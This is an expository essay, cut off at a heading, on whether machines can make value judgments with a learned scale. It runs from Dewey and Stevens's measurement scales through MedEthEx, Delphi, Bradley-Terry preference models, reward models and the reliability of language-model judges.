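# Can a machine learn to make value judgments by applying a learned scale to qualities?

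## What is a value judgment, and what would it mean to make one with a learned scale?

A value judgment is a judgment that something is good or bad, better or worse, right or wrong, kind or cruel. People make them about acts, laws, novels, dinners and each other. Engineers now build computer programs whose outputs resemble value judgments. Such a program takes in a text, perhaps a description of an act or a chatbot's answer to a question, and returns a numerical score for how good, fair or kind the act or answer is. The program learned the rule behind the score by training on verdicts that people had given. Whether it is making value judgments, or doing something else whose results often match them, depends largely on what we take a value judgment to be.

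### Judgments, reports and predictions

People easily mistake the value judgment "That was cruel" for two other claims. One is a report about people, "Most people call that cruel," which a survey could settle. The other is a prediction, "The next person you ask will call it cruel," which asking that person would settle. Neither claim commits the speaker to any view of the act. Someone can believe without contradiction that a punishment is unfair even though most people in a town call it fair, as reformers often do.

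In his Gifford lecture *The Construction Of Good*, the American philosopher John Dewey used pairs of ordinary words to distinguish statements of fact from value judgments: desired and desirable, enjoyed and enjoyable, satisfying and satisfactory. To call something enjoyed is to state a fact about it, like calling it sweet or red. A child who shouts "I want it" three times is only repeating a fact of this kind. To call something satisfactory is to claim that it meets certain conditions, that it "will do".

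Reports about oneself are not value judgments either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* illustrates this with ice cream. "I like ice cream" only reports a liking. A lactose-intolerant person makes a value judgment when she notices that ice cream gives her stomach aches, compares taking pills with buying a lactose-free brand, and concludes that the lactose-free brand is better. Her judgment is meant to change what she chooses.

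Dewey thought that a value judgment contains a prediction, since "it will do" is a claim about what will happen if one acts on the judgment. The prediction is about the consequences of the thing being judged, so a survey of opinions about that thing cannot test it. Knowing that a machine only predicts is therefore not enough to show that it isn't judging, because we also need to know what it predicts.

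Some philosophers would deny that reporting what people approve of differs from making a value judgment. If "good" just means "approved by most people", a view that derives partly from Hume, then a sufficiently accurate opinion poll would measure value. But this view implies that a reformer who calls a widely approved practice bad is contradicting himself, and he does not seem to be.

Matt Prewitt applied the distinction to AI in an essay for RadicalxChange, *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?* (2024). He points out that asking whether a picture has features people associate with beauty is different from asking whether it is beautiful. He also describes how the answers to these questions could diverge unnoticed. If people start to defer to a machine's predictions of their verdicts, their verdicts will move towards the predictions, and the machine's measured accuracy will rise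 even though the machine has not improved. That seems right, but Prewitt's conclusion is harder to accept. He concludes that we could learn nothing worth taking seriously from any test of an AI system's value judgments, because the human examiners are fallible too. By the same reasoning, nobody could find out that a friend has good judgment, yet Prewitt himself thinks people are right to let others influence their judgment.

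### Thin and thick concepts

Evaluative words differ in how much they describe. Calling an act selfish conveys that it was bad in some respect and that the agent put herself ahead of others, whereas calling it bad conveys almost nothing about what sort of act it was. Philosophers call concepts such as good, bad, right and wrong thin, and those such as selfish, cruel, kind and tactful thick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985 and described the use of thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". The fact that an act would be cruel is often a reason not to do it, and whether it is cruel depends on what happens.

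Williams held that thin concepts such as "good" guide action without describing the world. Moral realists think "good" also describes the world, because they believe there are facts about what is good. The line between thick concepts and plain descriptions is also unclear. The philosopher Frank Jackson suggested that it may be vague whether "honest" is partly evaluative or purely descriptive.

### Two replies to a friend

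Suppose a friend's father has died, and the friend writes to ask whether an earlier trip to the hospital would have saved him. It might have. The writer of reply A admits this in two sentences and adds that nobody could have known at the time. The writer of reply B tells the friend that no one could have been a more loving child and offers to come over that evening, but doesn't answer the question. A reader rates both replies from 0 to 4 on honesty and warmth, which are two attributes, or respects in which things can be compared. Reply A gets 3 for honesty and 1 for warmth, and reply B gets 1 for honesty and 3 for warmth. With honesty listed first, we can write these scores as A = (3, 1) and B = (1, 3).

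What one may do with these numbers depends on the scale, which is the rule for assigning numbers to things so that the numbers reflect relations among the things. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers and still preserve what they represent. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters. Mineral hardness is ranked from 1 to 10, but any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, the differences matter too. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30, but 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30, because the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, has a true zero, so it is meaningful to say that one thing is twice as long as another, and only a change of unit preserves what the numbers represent.

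A rating from 0 to 4 looks like an interval scale but may be only ordinal. *Measurement in Science*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that when people mark their agreement from 1 to 7 in a survey, there is no reason at the outset to think that the step from 5 to 6 is the same increase in strength of opinion as the step from 6 to 7. The same problem affects the two replies, whose ratings each add up to 4. If the five steps of warmth are renumbered from 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 to 0, 1, 2, 5, 6, their order is unchanged and nobody has revised an opinion about how warm anything is, but A still totals 4 while B now totals 6. If the ratings are only ordinal, both numberings are equally valid, so the tie is not evidence that the replies are equally good.

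Stevens wrote that, strictly, people should not average ordinal ratings, but that they do and often get fruitful results, so he advised caution and saw little use in a ban. Statisticians have disputed his whole typology of scales, and Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. Even so, anyone who adds a score for honesty to a score for warmth has assumed something about the size of the steps between scores, whatever the scale is called.

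### Learning the scale

A model, in the sense that matters here, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, from a handful in the simplest cases to billions in a large language model. To train one on labelled examples, engineers feed it items that people have already scored. For each item the program computes its own score, and the training procedure shifts the adjustable numbers slightly so as to shrink the gap between the two. After many rounds the formula, if all goes well, gives sensible scores to items that nobody has labelled. Training on comparisons differs in that people state only which of two items is better, and the procedure shifts the numbers until preferred items tend to come out higher. (The usual recipe uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one item.)

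Comparisons between replies can narrow down the weights. Let the score be honesty times *h* plus warmth times *w*, with both weights positive and the ratings treated as an interval scale. If people prefer A to B, then 3*h* + *w* must exceed *h* + 3*w*, so *h* > *w*. If they also prefer a third reply, C = (2, 4), to A, then 2*h* + 4*w* must exceed 3*h* + *w*, so *h* < 3*w*. The weight of honesty is therefore between one and three times the weight of warmth. More comparisons would narrow the range, provided that people's preferences fit a formula of this shape.

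The claim under test is that a machine makes a value judgment when it detects the attributes of a case, applies learned weights to them, and places the case on a scale from worse to better. A teacher who marks essays for argument and style and then combines the marks does something similar. Large models seldom have a separate component for each attribute. They take in text and output one number, and we need experiments to find out whether anything they compute in between corresponds to these steps.

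Warmth is plausibly a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates, and honesty may be one too. If so, a machine that detects these qualities in the first step has either already done some evaluating before it applies any weight, or has detected only something that tends to accompany them.

### Plato, Bentham and Mill on measuring value

The idea that good choice is a kind of measurement goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras*. Socrates asks why people do what they know to be worse. The common answer is that pleasure overcomes them. Socrates replies that if pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, this absurdly means that people do evil because good overcomes them. He thinks they actually misjudge size, because pleasures, like objects, look larger when they are near. A person should therefore weigh pleasures and pains "like a practised weigher" (W.R.M. Lamb's 1924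 translation), taking their nearness and remoteness into account, and choose whichever side is heavier. Socrates argues that this art of measurement would save us from the errors that appearances cause.

The argument depends on the premise that good things differ only in how much pleasure they contain. Protagoras at first objects that some pleasant things are not good, and the argument succeeds only once he stops objecting. Socrates also does not explain how to do the measuring. He says "we shall consider some other time" what sort of art it is, and the dialogue does not return to the question.

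Aristotle, by contrast, counted justice among the qualities, together with health and paleness. He held that qualities come in degrees but are not equal or unequal in the way that lengths are. This roughly means that qualities can be ordered but not measured in units.

Jeremy Bentham supplied the procedure that Socrates had put off. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he lists seven circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, its duration, its certainty, its nearness in time, its fecundity (the chance that more of the same follows), its purity (the chance that the opposite does not follow) and its extent (the number of people it affects). To assess an act, Bentham subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure for each person affected, then adds up the results. If the sum is on the side of pleasure, the act has a good tendency.

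Bentham's calculation requires what Stevens calls a ratio scale. Its verdict depends on whether the total is above or below zero, so pleasure must have a true zero and a unit that holds across kinds of pleasure and across persons. Bentham gives no operation for finding the unit of intensity. He observes that people valuing an estate in land never consider how intense its pleasures will be, because that depends on what each owner does with it. He did not expect anyone to run the whole calculation before every moral judgment, but recommended keeping it in view and trying to approach it. The problem of units was still unresolved in the 1930s, when, Stevens reports, a committee of the British Association debated for seven years whether sensation can be measured at all and failed to agree. One member held that a law relating sensation to stimulus was meaningless until someone defined what it means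 to add sensations.

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill kept pleasure as the standard but argued that its quality matters as well as its quantity. To compare the quality of two pleasures, he proposed relying on people who have experienced both. The more desirable pleasure is the one that all or almost all of them prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill added that quantity has no better test, since the only way to learn which of two pains is sharper is to ask people who have felt both.

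This is close to training a model on comparisons, though Mill is stricter about who may judge, since his judges must know both sides. For the two replies, that would mean people who have grieved and have received both sorts of letter, and not every rater has. Mill also allows that the judges might refuse to trade the better pleasure for any quantity of the other. A weighted sum can reproduce that refusal on a scale that stops at 4. If one step of honesty weighs more than four steps of warmth, no amount of warmth can make up for a lost step of honesty. This would not work if quantities had no limit, because enough of the lesser good would always outweigh the greater.

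By Dewey's distinction, the preference of experienced people is, by itself, a fact about them. Mill's test keeps to this distinction if he meant their preference as evidence of value, but not if he meant that value consists in the preference. His remark that from this verdict "there can be no appeal" suggests the second reading, though a court's verdict can be final and still be wrong. Dewey doubted that anyone could rank values once and for all in a table. He thought most serious conflicts are between one good thing and another, as with the two replies.

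### Three objections

Critics of the three-step claim tend to conflate objections to different parts of it. Prewitt, for example, argues in the same essay that nobody can measure values and that predicting a verdict is not the same as giving one.

One objection is that values do not fit a scale. Honesty and warmth may have no common unit, and the two replies may even be what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal.

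Another objection is that nobody can learn evaluative concepts from examples alone. John McDowell argued that an outsider who did not understand the point of calling things cruel could not work out which new cases insiders would call cruel. Defenders of the shapelessness thesis hold that those cases share no pattern that can be stated in non-evaluative terms.

The remaining objection is that a machine might score things on a sound scale and apply every concept correctly without judging anything, just as a kitchen scale weighs flour without having a view about it.

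## How did machine ethics teach programs to score right and wrong?

AI researchers in machine ethics try to build programs that take moral considerations into account. Two of these programs learned from people's verdicts how to rank actions. MedEthEx (2006) handles one kind of medical dilemma, and people must first describe each case in numbers. Delphi (2021) takes a few words about almost any act and returns a verdict.

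### From Bentham to a list of duties

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began by programming Bentham's calculation. Bentham had no unit of pleasure, so the user of their program, Jeremy, has to guess how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be for each person it affects, and how likely that is. The program turns the pleasantness into a whole number from −2 to 2 and the likelihood into 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two, and adds up the products for everyone affected. A very likely mild pleasure therefore counts for more (0.8) than an unlikely great one (0.4).

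Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, rejected Bentham's theory because it could permit killing one person to save five, which conflicts with a common intuition. They preferred the theory of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override any of them. Ross offered only intuition for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case. Anderson and colleagues wanted a program to learn how to decide this from cases on which ethicists agree.

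### One patient in numbers

MedEthEx covers a dilemma in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and a health care worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The duties at stake are nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. A person rates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe, preventable harm, and 2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. For autonomy, trying again always gets −1. Accepting the refusal gets 2 if the worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and 1 if not.

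Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, though his infection will probably kill him and the drug would almost certainly cure it. With the duties in the order above, trying again gets (2, 2, −1) and accepting his refusal gets (−2, −2, 2). Subtracting the ratings for trying again from those for accepting gives (−4, −4, 3), so accepting does much worse on harm and benefit but better on autonomy. The ethicists judged that the worker should still accept, because the decision is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body.

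Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on this case and three others. The table gives the ratings of the preferred action minus those of the other action.

| Case | Preferred action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic refused on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Relief of symptoms refused because of untrue rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Life-extending chemotherapy refused in denial of cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
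| Cosmetic surgery refused, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The program also received the same four cases with the actions swapped, as examples of what it should not prefer. It then searched for a rule by inductive logic programming, a technique for finding logical conditions that hold for every positive example and for no negative one. Under the rule it found, one action is preferable to another if the differences between their ratings meet any of these conditions:

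- autonomy is at least 3;
- nonmaleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1;
- nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2;
- beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

The antibiotic case meets the condition on autonomy alone. Swapping the actions changes the differences to (4, 4, −3), which meet none of the conditions, so the program recommends accepting the refusal. In words, Anderson and colleagues' rule is that the worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or violate beneficence severely.

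The ratings allow for 18 different cases, and four were enough to yield a rule that covers them all. This result is less impressive because whoever assigned the ratings had already settled the hardest questions. To count as fully autonomous, a decision must rest on sufficient understanding and be free of outside pressure and of internal constraints such as pain or irrational fears. The refusal on religious grounds passed this test, and the refusal based on rumours did not. A critic might ask why a false rumour undermines a patient's autonomy if a false religious belief would not, and somebody has to answer that question before giving the program a 2 or a 1.

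During training, an ethicist entered the ratings and stated which action was right. Anderson and colleagues drew on the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and on the ethicist on their own team, for the judgments about which action was right. When a health care worker consults the program, she answers questions about her patient, and an interface based on ethicists' knowledge converts her answers into ratings.

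### Could weights have done the same?

Anderson and colleagues claim that weights on the duties could not capture how the duties relate. The table confirms this. Let the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy be *n*, *b* and *a*, all positive. The antibiotic case requires 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*n* + 2*b* > 2*a*, and therefore 4*n* + 4*b* > 4*a*. Together these imply 3*a* > 4*a*, which is impossible.

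However, this argument takes the size of the steps between ratings for granted. If we rate accepting a fully autonomous decision 8 instead of 2, the order of the ratings stays the same, but weights of 4 for nonmaleficence, 2 for beneficence and 3 for autonomy now reproduce the rule's verdict in all 18 cases. So a weighted sum fails on the scale that the researchers chose, but their cases don't show that the duties can't be weighed. The verdicts require a fully autonomous refusal to outweigh any harm and benefit that the ratings can express.

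### GenEth and its test

MedEthEx had a fixed list of duties. Its successor, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), starts with an empty list, and an ethicist adds to it case by case. If two cases have identical ratings but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then either name a feature that distinguishes the cases or allow a wider range of ratings for an existing feature. In one example, a car can take control from its driver. After six cases, GenEth had a rule under which, among other things, the car should stop a driver from speeding unless speeding might save a life, as when the driver is taking a passenger to a hospital.

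To test GenEth's rules, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and on every question most of them gave the program's answer. But 60% of the questions used cases from GenEth's training, and one of the five was the project's ethicist, whose answers all matched the program's. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or 85%.

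The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma the Andersons had built MedEthEx for. The Andersons thought they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. If so, some of the ethicists may have differed from the program in how they read a case rather than in how they weighed the duties.

### Delphi and the Norm Bank

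Other researchers trained neural networks to classify moral cases, or looked for moral distinctions that language models had learned from ordinary text. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021, combined a large language model with a very large collection of human verdicts. It needs no ratings, and it outputs "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

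The verdicts come from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lists its four main sources. Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday norms, supplied about 1.5 million items, and Moral Stories, a set of short narratives, supplied 144,000. Another 28,000 came from Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive social media posts, and 21,000 from ETHICS, which contains clear-cut moral scenarios.

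The total includes many variants of the same judgment. The researchers turned statements into questions and added context. They also reversed verdicts, partly by automatic means. For example, they took the norm that it is kind to protect others' feelings and added the statement that it is rude to do so, which Delphi was trained to reject.

Delphi accepts three forms of question. In the free-form mode, the user describes an act, and Delphi returns one of three classes (good, discretionary or bad) with a short comment such as "it's rude". In the yes/no mode, the user enters a claim such as "women cannot be scientists", and Delphi agrees or disagrees, also with a comment. The relative mode, which draws on a fifth dataset called Scruples, ranks two acts by how acceptable they are. The free-form classes form a very coarse ordinal scale, in which rudeness and murder fall into the same class and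 are distinguished only by the comments.

The researchers built Delphi by training a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, already adapted to common-sense questions, to produce the Norm Bank's answer to each item. Crowdworkers then checked its answers to 1,000 unseen items and judged 92.8% of them correct. The language model GPT-3 reached 60.2% without examples in its prompt and 82.8% with them, while GPT-4 reached 79.5% without them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. Jiang and colleagues also found that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with a thousandth of the training data and 93.2% with all of it. Most of Delphi's ability to match the crowdworkers therefore seems to come from what the model had learned before it was trained on the bulk of the Norm Bank.

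Delphi is fairly good at adjusting its verdicts to context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. The researchers wrote 259 situations to test this. When they added context to a simple act, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as the participants' verdict. When they also counted how far the verdict moved, agreement was only 74.5%.

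### Where Delphi failed

Members of the public got stranger verdicts from Delphi. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi answered "it's okay" to spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and called the spending wasteful only at $15 billion. Visitors to the website also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Within days the site carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to tick three boxes before they could ask anything. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reported that the researchers conceded Delphi struggled with unlawful acts, writing that being in a hurry should never make it acceptable to run a red light.

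For a more systematic test, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often for groups such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the rejection rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the rejections may therefore reflect whether people actually enjoy a right, not whether they should.

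Delphi's verdicts also depend on whose judgments it learned from. Most of the crowdworkers were educated white Americans. Delphi's output for eating with the left hand in India is "it is normal", although people there consider it unclean and offensive.

### From the preprint to the 2025 paper

Between the first preprint of October 2021 and the journal paper of 2025, the researchers added two variants of Delphi and changed how they described the original. In their 2022 revision of the preprint, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) moved the relative mode to an appendix and presented Delphi as an application of the American philosopher John Rawls's work. In 1951 Rawls proposed looking for patterns in people's judgments about many particular cases. He later added that ethical theory must work from principles as well as from judgments, so that principles of justice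 can overrule widely held judgments. He called this reflective equilibrium, and Anderson and colleagues had appealed to the same idea for MedEthEx.

Jiang and colleagues also changed how they described Delphi's accuracy. In the revised preprint, they wrote that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. In the 2025 paper, they wrote that its predictions match the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, which no longer implies that the crowdworkers were right. They also wrote that Delphi is not ready to serve as an authority on everyday ethical decisions.

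One variant, Delphi+, received extra training on 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about gender, race and other identities, after crowdworkers had corrected the answers they thought wrong. It rejected 0.7% of the human rights statements, about half as many as Delphi. The other variant, a hybrid new in the 2025 paper, splits a description into parts and gets Delphi's verdict on each part and on several paraphrases. It adds the verdicts of rules taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", and then looks for the overall verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than the original Delphi on morally charged queries designed to make Delphi err, but 2% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

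### A verdict that nobody gave

The best-known academic critique responds to the first version of the preprint, which described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people believe to be right. In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reply that even a perfect model of this kind could only match a poll of the people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it. Yet Delphi outputs "it's wrong" without mentioning a poll. They argue that a statement of that form is a prescription, so Delphi turns facts about what people think into verdicts about what one should do.

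Talat and colleagues add that averaging people's judgments cannot justify such verdicts. In a famous contest, the average of many guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. They think it is a category error to treat morality this way, because no one can look up the right answer. Moral realists might disagree, but the objection holds either way. Guesses about an ox average out because people err in different directions, whereas a shared prejudice pushes their judgments the same way, so asking more people doesn't help. Talat and colleagues give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is the majority view in some parts of Europe.

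According to Talat and colleagues, Delphi is trained to give each possible answer a probability. Returning the likeliest answer is closer to taking a majority vote than to averaging, but their criticism applies to both. They write that people form their ethical views by arguing with one another, and that nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it accountable. The crowdworkers can't answer for its verdicts either, since they never saw the new cases. Talat and colleagues also point out that some verdicts aren't moral at all, such as "it's bad" for drinking soy milk if one is allergic to soy.

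In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues respond to such criticism that Delphi predicts moral judgments and does not prescribe a moral truth. They released the Norm Bank as a record of what particular participants thought, without endorsing those views. They also argue that learning from many people's judgments leaves less room for researchers' own values than starting from principles would. Researchers can still use principles afterwards to correct the crowd's biases, they add, as Rawls proposed.

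This answers part of the critique. If Delphi's output were "most of our annotators would call this wrong", few people would mistake it for a prescription. But the researchers also used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-generated stories, where its predictions determined what readers saw. The hybrid has another problem, because someone had to choose the rules that correct the crowd. By choosing Gert's, the researchers brought back the reliance on their own values that they had hoped to reduce.

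### Reading the case and weighing it

In MedEthEx and GenEth, people evaluate the features of each case, and the program learns only how to weigh the results. An ethicist decides that a harm is severe, or that a patient's denial of his cancer makes his refusal less than autonomous, and the program then works only with triples of whole numbers. Delphi has to learn to evaluate the features as well. Nobody tells it that pleasing a child is a poor reason for killing a bear, or how much the reason matters, and it has no separate component for judging the reason or for weighing it.

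This affects whether people can find out why a verdict is wrong. If MedEthEx gives bad advice about a patient, a doctor can check the ratings and the four conditions to see whether someone misjudged the patient or the rule is at fault. When Delphi approves of spending $15 million on Christmas presents, its training may have failed to link that sum with extravagance or may have given extravagance too little weight, and the output doesn't show which.

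## How do preference models turn human comparisons into a score?

Delphi puts rudeness and murder in the same class. A scale that coarse can't show an engineer which of two acceptable chatbot answers is better. Asking people to rate each answer out of ten would give finer numbers, but one reader's 6 may be another's 8. Engineers therefore usually ask people only which of two answers is better, then use many of these choices to train a preference model, which gives each answer its own score.

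### From choices to a scale

The method comes from psychology. In the 1920s L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure things that have no physical unit, such as how serious people think various crimes are. He supposed that each crime has a fixed position on a hidden scale, but that the impression it makes varies from one occasion to the next. Someone who compares two crimes picks whichever seems worse at that moment. When the two are far apart on the scale, nearly all the choices go the same way. The closer they are, the more often the variation reverses their order and the more evenly the choices split, so the split can be used to estimate the distance between them.

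Thurstone assumed that the variation follows a bell curve. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler formula. Each item has a hidden strength *p*, a positive number, and the probability that people choose A over B is *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B)). If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, people choose A three times in four. Replacing each strength by its natural logarithm, *r*, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *p*(A) gives the form that engineers use today:

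P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) connect this to Thurstone's picture in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The formula follows exactly if the impressions vary according to the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a bell curve.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so the scale has no true zero, and a negative score does not mean that an answer is bad. If the formula describes people's choices correctly, the scale is at least an interval scale in Stevens's terms.

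To test that condition, suppose people compare three summaries of a news article, and 75% prefer B to A while 75% prefer A to C. Odds of three to one correspond to a gap of ln 3, or 1.10, so B is 1.10 above A and A is 1.10 above C. That puts B 2.20 above C, so the formula predicts that 90% of people prefer B to C.

Now suppose that only 60% do. A 60 to 40 split requires a gap of 0.41, but the other two results together require 2.20, so no three scores can reproduce all the percentages. Training would produce a compromise. If people compared each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores would put B about 0.49 above A and A about 0.49 above C. The order would be right, but the predicted percentages of 62%, 62% and 73% would all be wrong.

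A result of 60% could arise even if every reader ranked the summaries consistently. Suppose half the readers rank them B, A, C, a quarter rank them A, C, B, 15% rank them C, B, A, and 10% rank them B, C, A. Then 75% prefer B to A, 75% prefer A to C, and 60% prefer B to C. Readers may also judge one pair on accuracy and another on readability. And if only twenty people took part, the discrepancy could be chance. The result would show only that these percentages do not come from one position per summary plus the kind of variation that the formula assumes.

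The gap between two scores measures how often people prefer one summary to the other, not how much better it is. A gap of 1.10 means that people choose the higher-scoring summary three times in four. If two summaries differ only in a typing error, nearly everyone will prefer the clean one, so the gap will be large although the improvement is tiny. If two summaries take opposite political angles, half the readers may think one is far better and the other half may think it is far worse, and the gap will be zero.

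### Training on comparisons

A list of hidden strengths would cover only the summaries that people had compared. A chatbot can always produce new answers, so engineers train a language model to compute the score from the text itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard design. As a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for each word or piece of a word. Normally the model uses these numbers to predict the next word. To turn it into a preference model, engineers take the hidden state at the end of the text, multiply each number by a learned weight, and add up the products to get the score.

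This last step is a weighted sum, like the formula for the two condolence letters, in which honesty and warmth each had a weight. But nobody has assigned any number in the hidden state to honesty or warmth, and training changes those numbers along with the weights. The weighted sum is therefore no evidence that the model detects attributes and weighs them.

For each pair of answers, training uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the human choice:

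loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is ahead by 2.20, the probability is 0.9 and the loss is 0.11. If it is behind by 2.20, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. The adjustment to each score gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, so it is nine times as large when the chosen answer is behind by 2.20 as when it is ahead by 2.20. Lambert notes that engineers usually go through the comparisons only once, to avoid fitting the model too closely to those pairs.

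The two answers in a pair respond to the same request. If a model added 5 to the score of every condolence letter but not to any recipe's, its loss would not change. The comparisons therefore do not show that a letter with a score of 4 is a better piece of writing than a recipe with a score of 2.

Engineers call a preference model a reward model when they use its scores to train another model, such as a chatbot. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that this method still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula. An answer's score is implicit in how much more likely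 training has made that answer.

### Scoring against a rubric

Unlike a preference model, a rubric shows which attributes produced a score. For the condolence letter, a rubric might give three points for answering the question about the hospital, two for acknowledging the loss and two for not blaming the friend. A language model then checks the letter against each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Researchers have also written rubrics for moral reasoning, as in the benchmark MoReBench. As with MedEthEx, a critic can check each item in a rubric separately. However, whoever writes the rubric usually sets the weights, so the model applies a scale that it did not learn from comparisons.

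*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that, in early work, strong models used as judges agreed with human preferences in over 80% of ordinary chat comparisons. It also lists known faults: the order in which two answers are presented can affect a judge's verdict, and judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves.

Language models and people now often agree on individual rubric items. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and a language model scored answers to legal tasks, and the model agreed with the experts on 79% of items on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), which used rubric scores as training rewards, agreement was 89% and kappa was 0.76, though the human raters were two of the paper's own researchers. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) is closer to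 value judgments, because its rubrics concern the values that AI agents display in their actions. Three psychologists and a model gave the same score to 92% of 1,080 items. When they differed, the model had most often given full marks for a criterion that the psychologists thought was only partly met.

These figures depend heavily on what the rubric asks for. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares the ratings that the same five models and three people gave the same answers to questions about culture under different rubrics. When the rubric concerned the quality of the work, the correlation between models and people was 88% as high as the correlation among the people. Under two more subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high.

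Agreement among model judges can be measured without human labour, but it doesn't show that they agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of a rubric made the models agree more with each other but no more with people. If the models all misread "tactful" in the same way, they would agree with each other just as if they all understood it.

Even a comparison with human raters can make a model judge look better than it is. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that a model agreed with human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, and treats this level of agreement as the practical ceiling. But it compared the model with the raters' consensus, while it compared the raters with one another individually. A consensus is easier to match because individual quirks partly cancel out. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, the same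 mismatch made models look better than human raters on one rubric, and the advantage disappeared once the mismatch was corrected.

A model can also choose the better answer for poor reasons, so its agreement with people's choices doesn't show that its reasons match theirs. Generative reward models write a critique of both answers before they choose one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared such critiques with human ones. Among correct verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from 2025. In one example, a model chose the better of two answers on the causes of the French Revolution, but wrote that both were factually correct and praised the structure of the one it chose. The human critic had rejected the other answer for its historical errors. Wang and colleagues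 found almost no such mismatches in mathematics, which they explain by the number of possible answers, because a bad argument seldom leads to the right number, while a guess between two options is right half the time. The percentages are approximate because the researchers used another language model to decide whether each critique matched the human one.

### A learned scorer of prose

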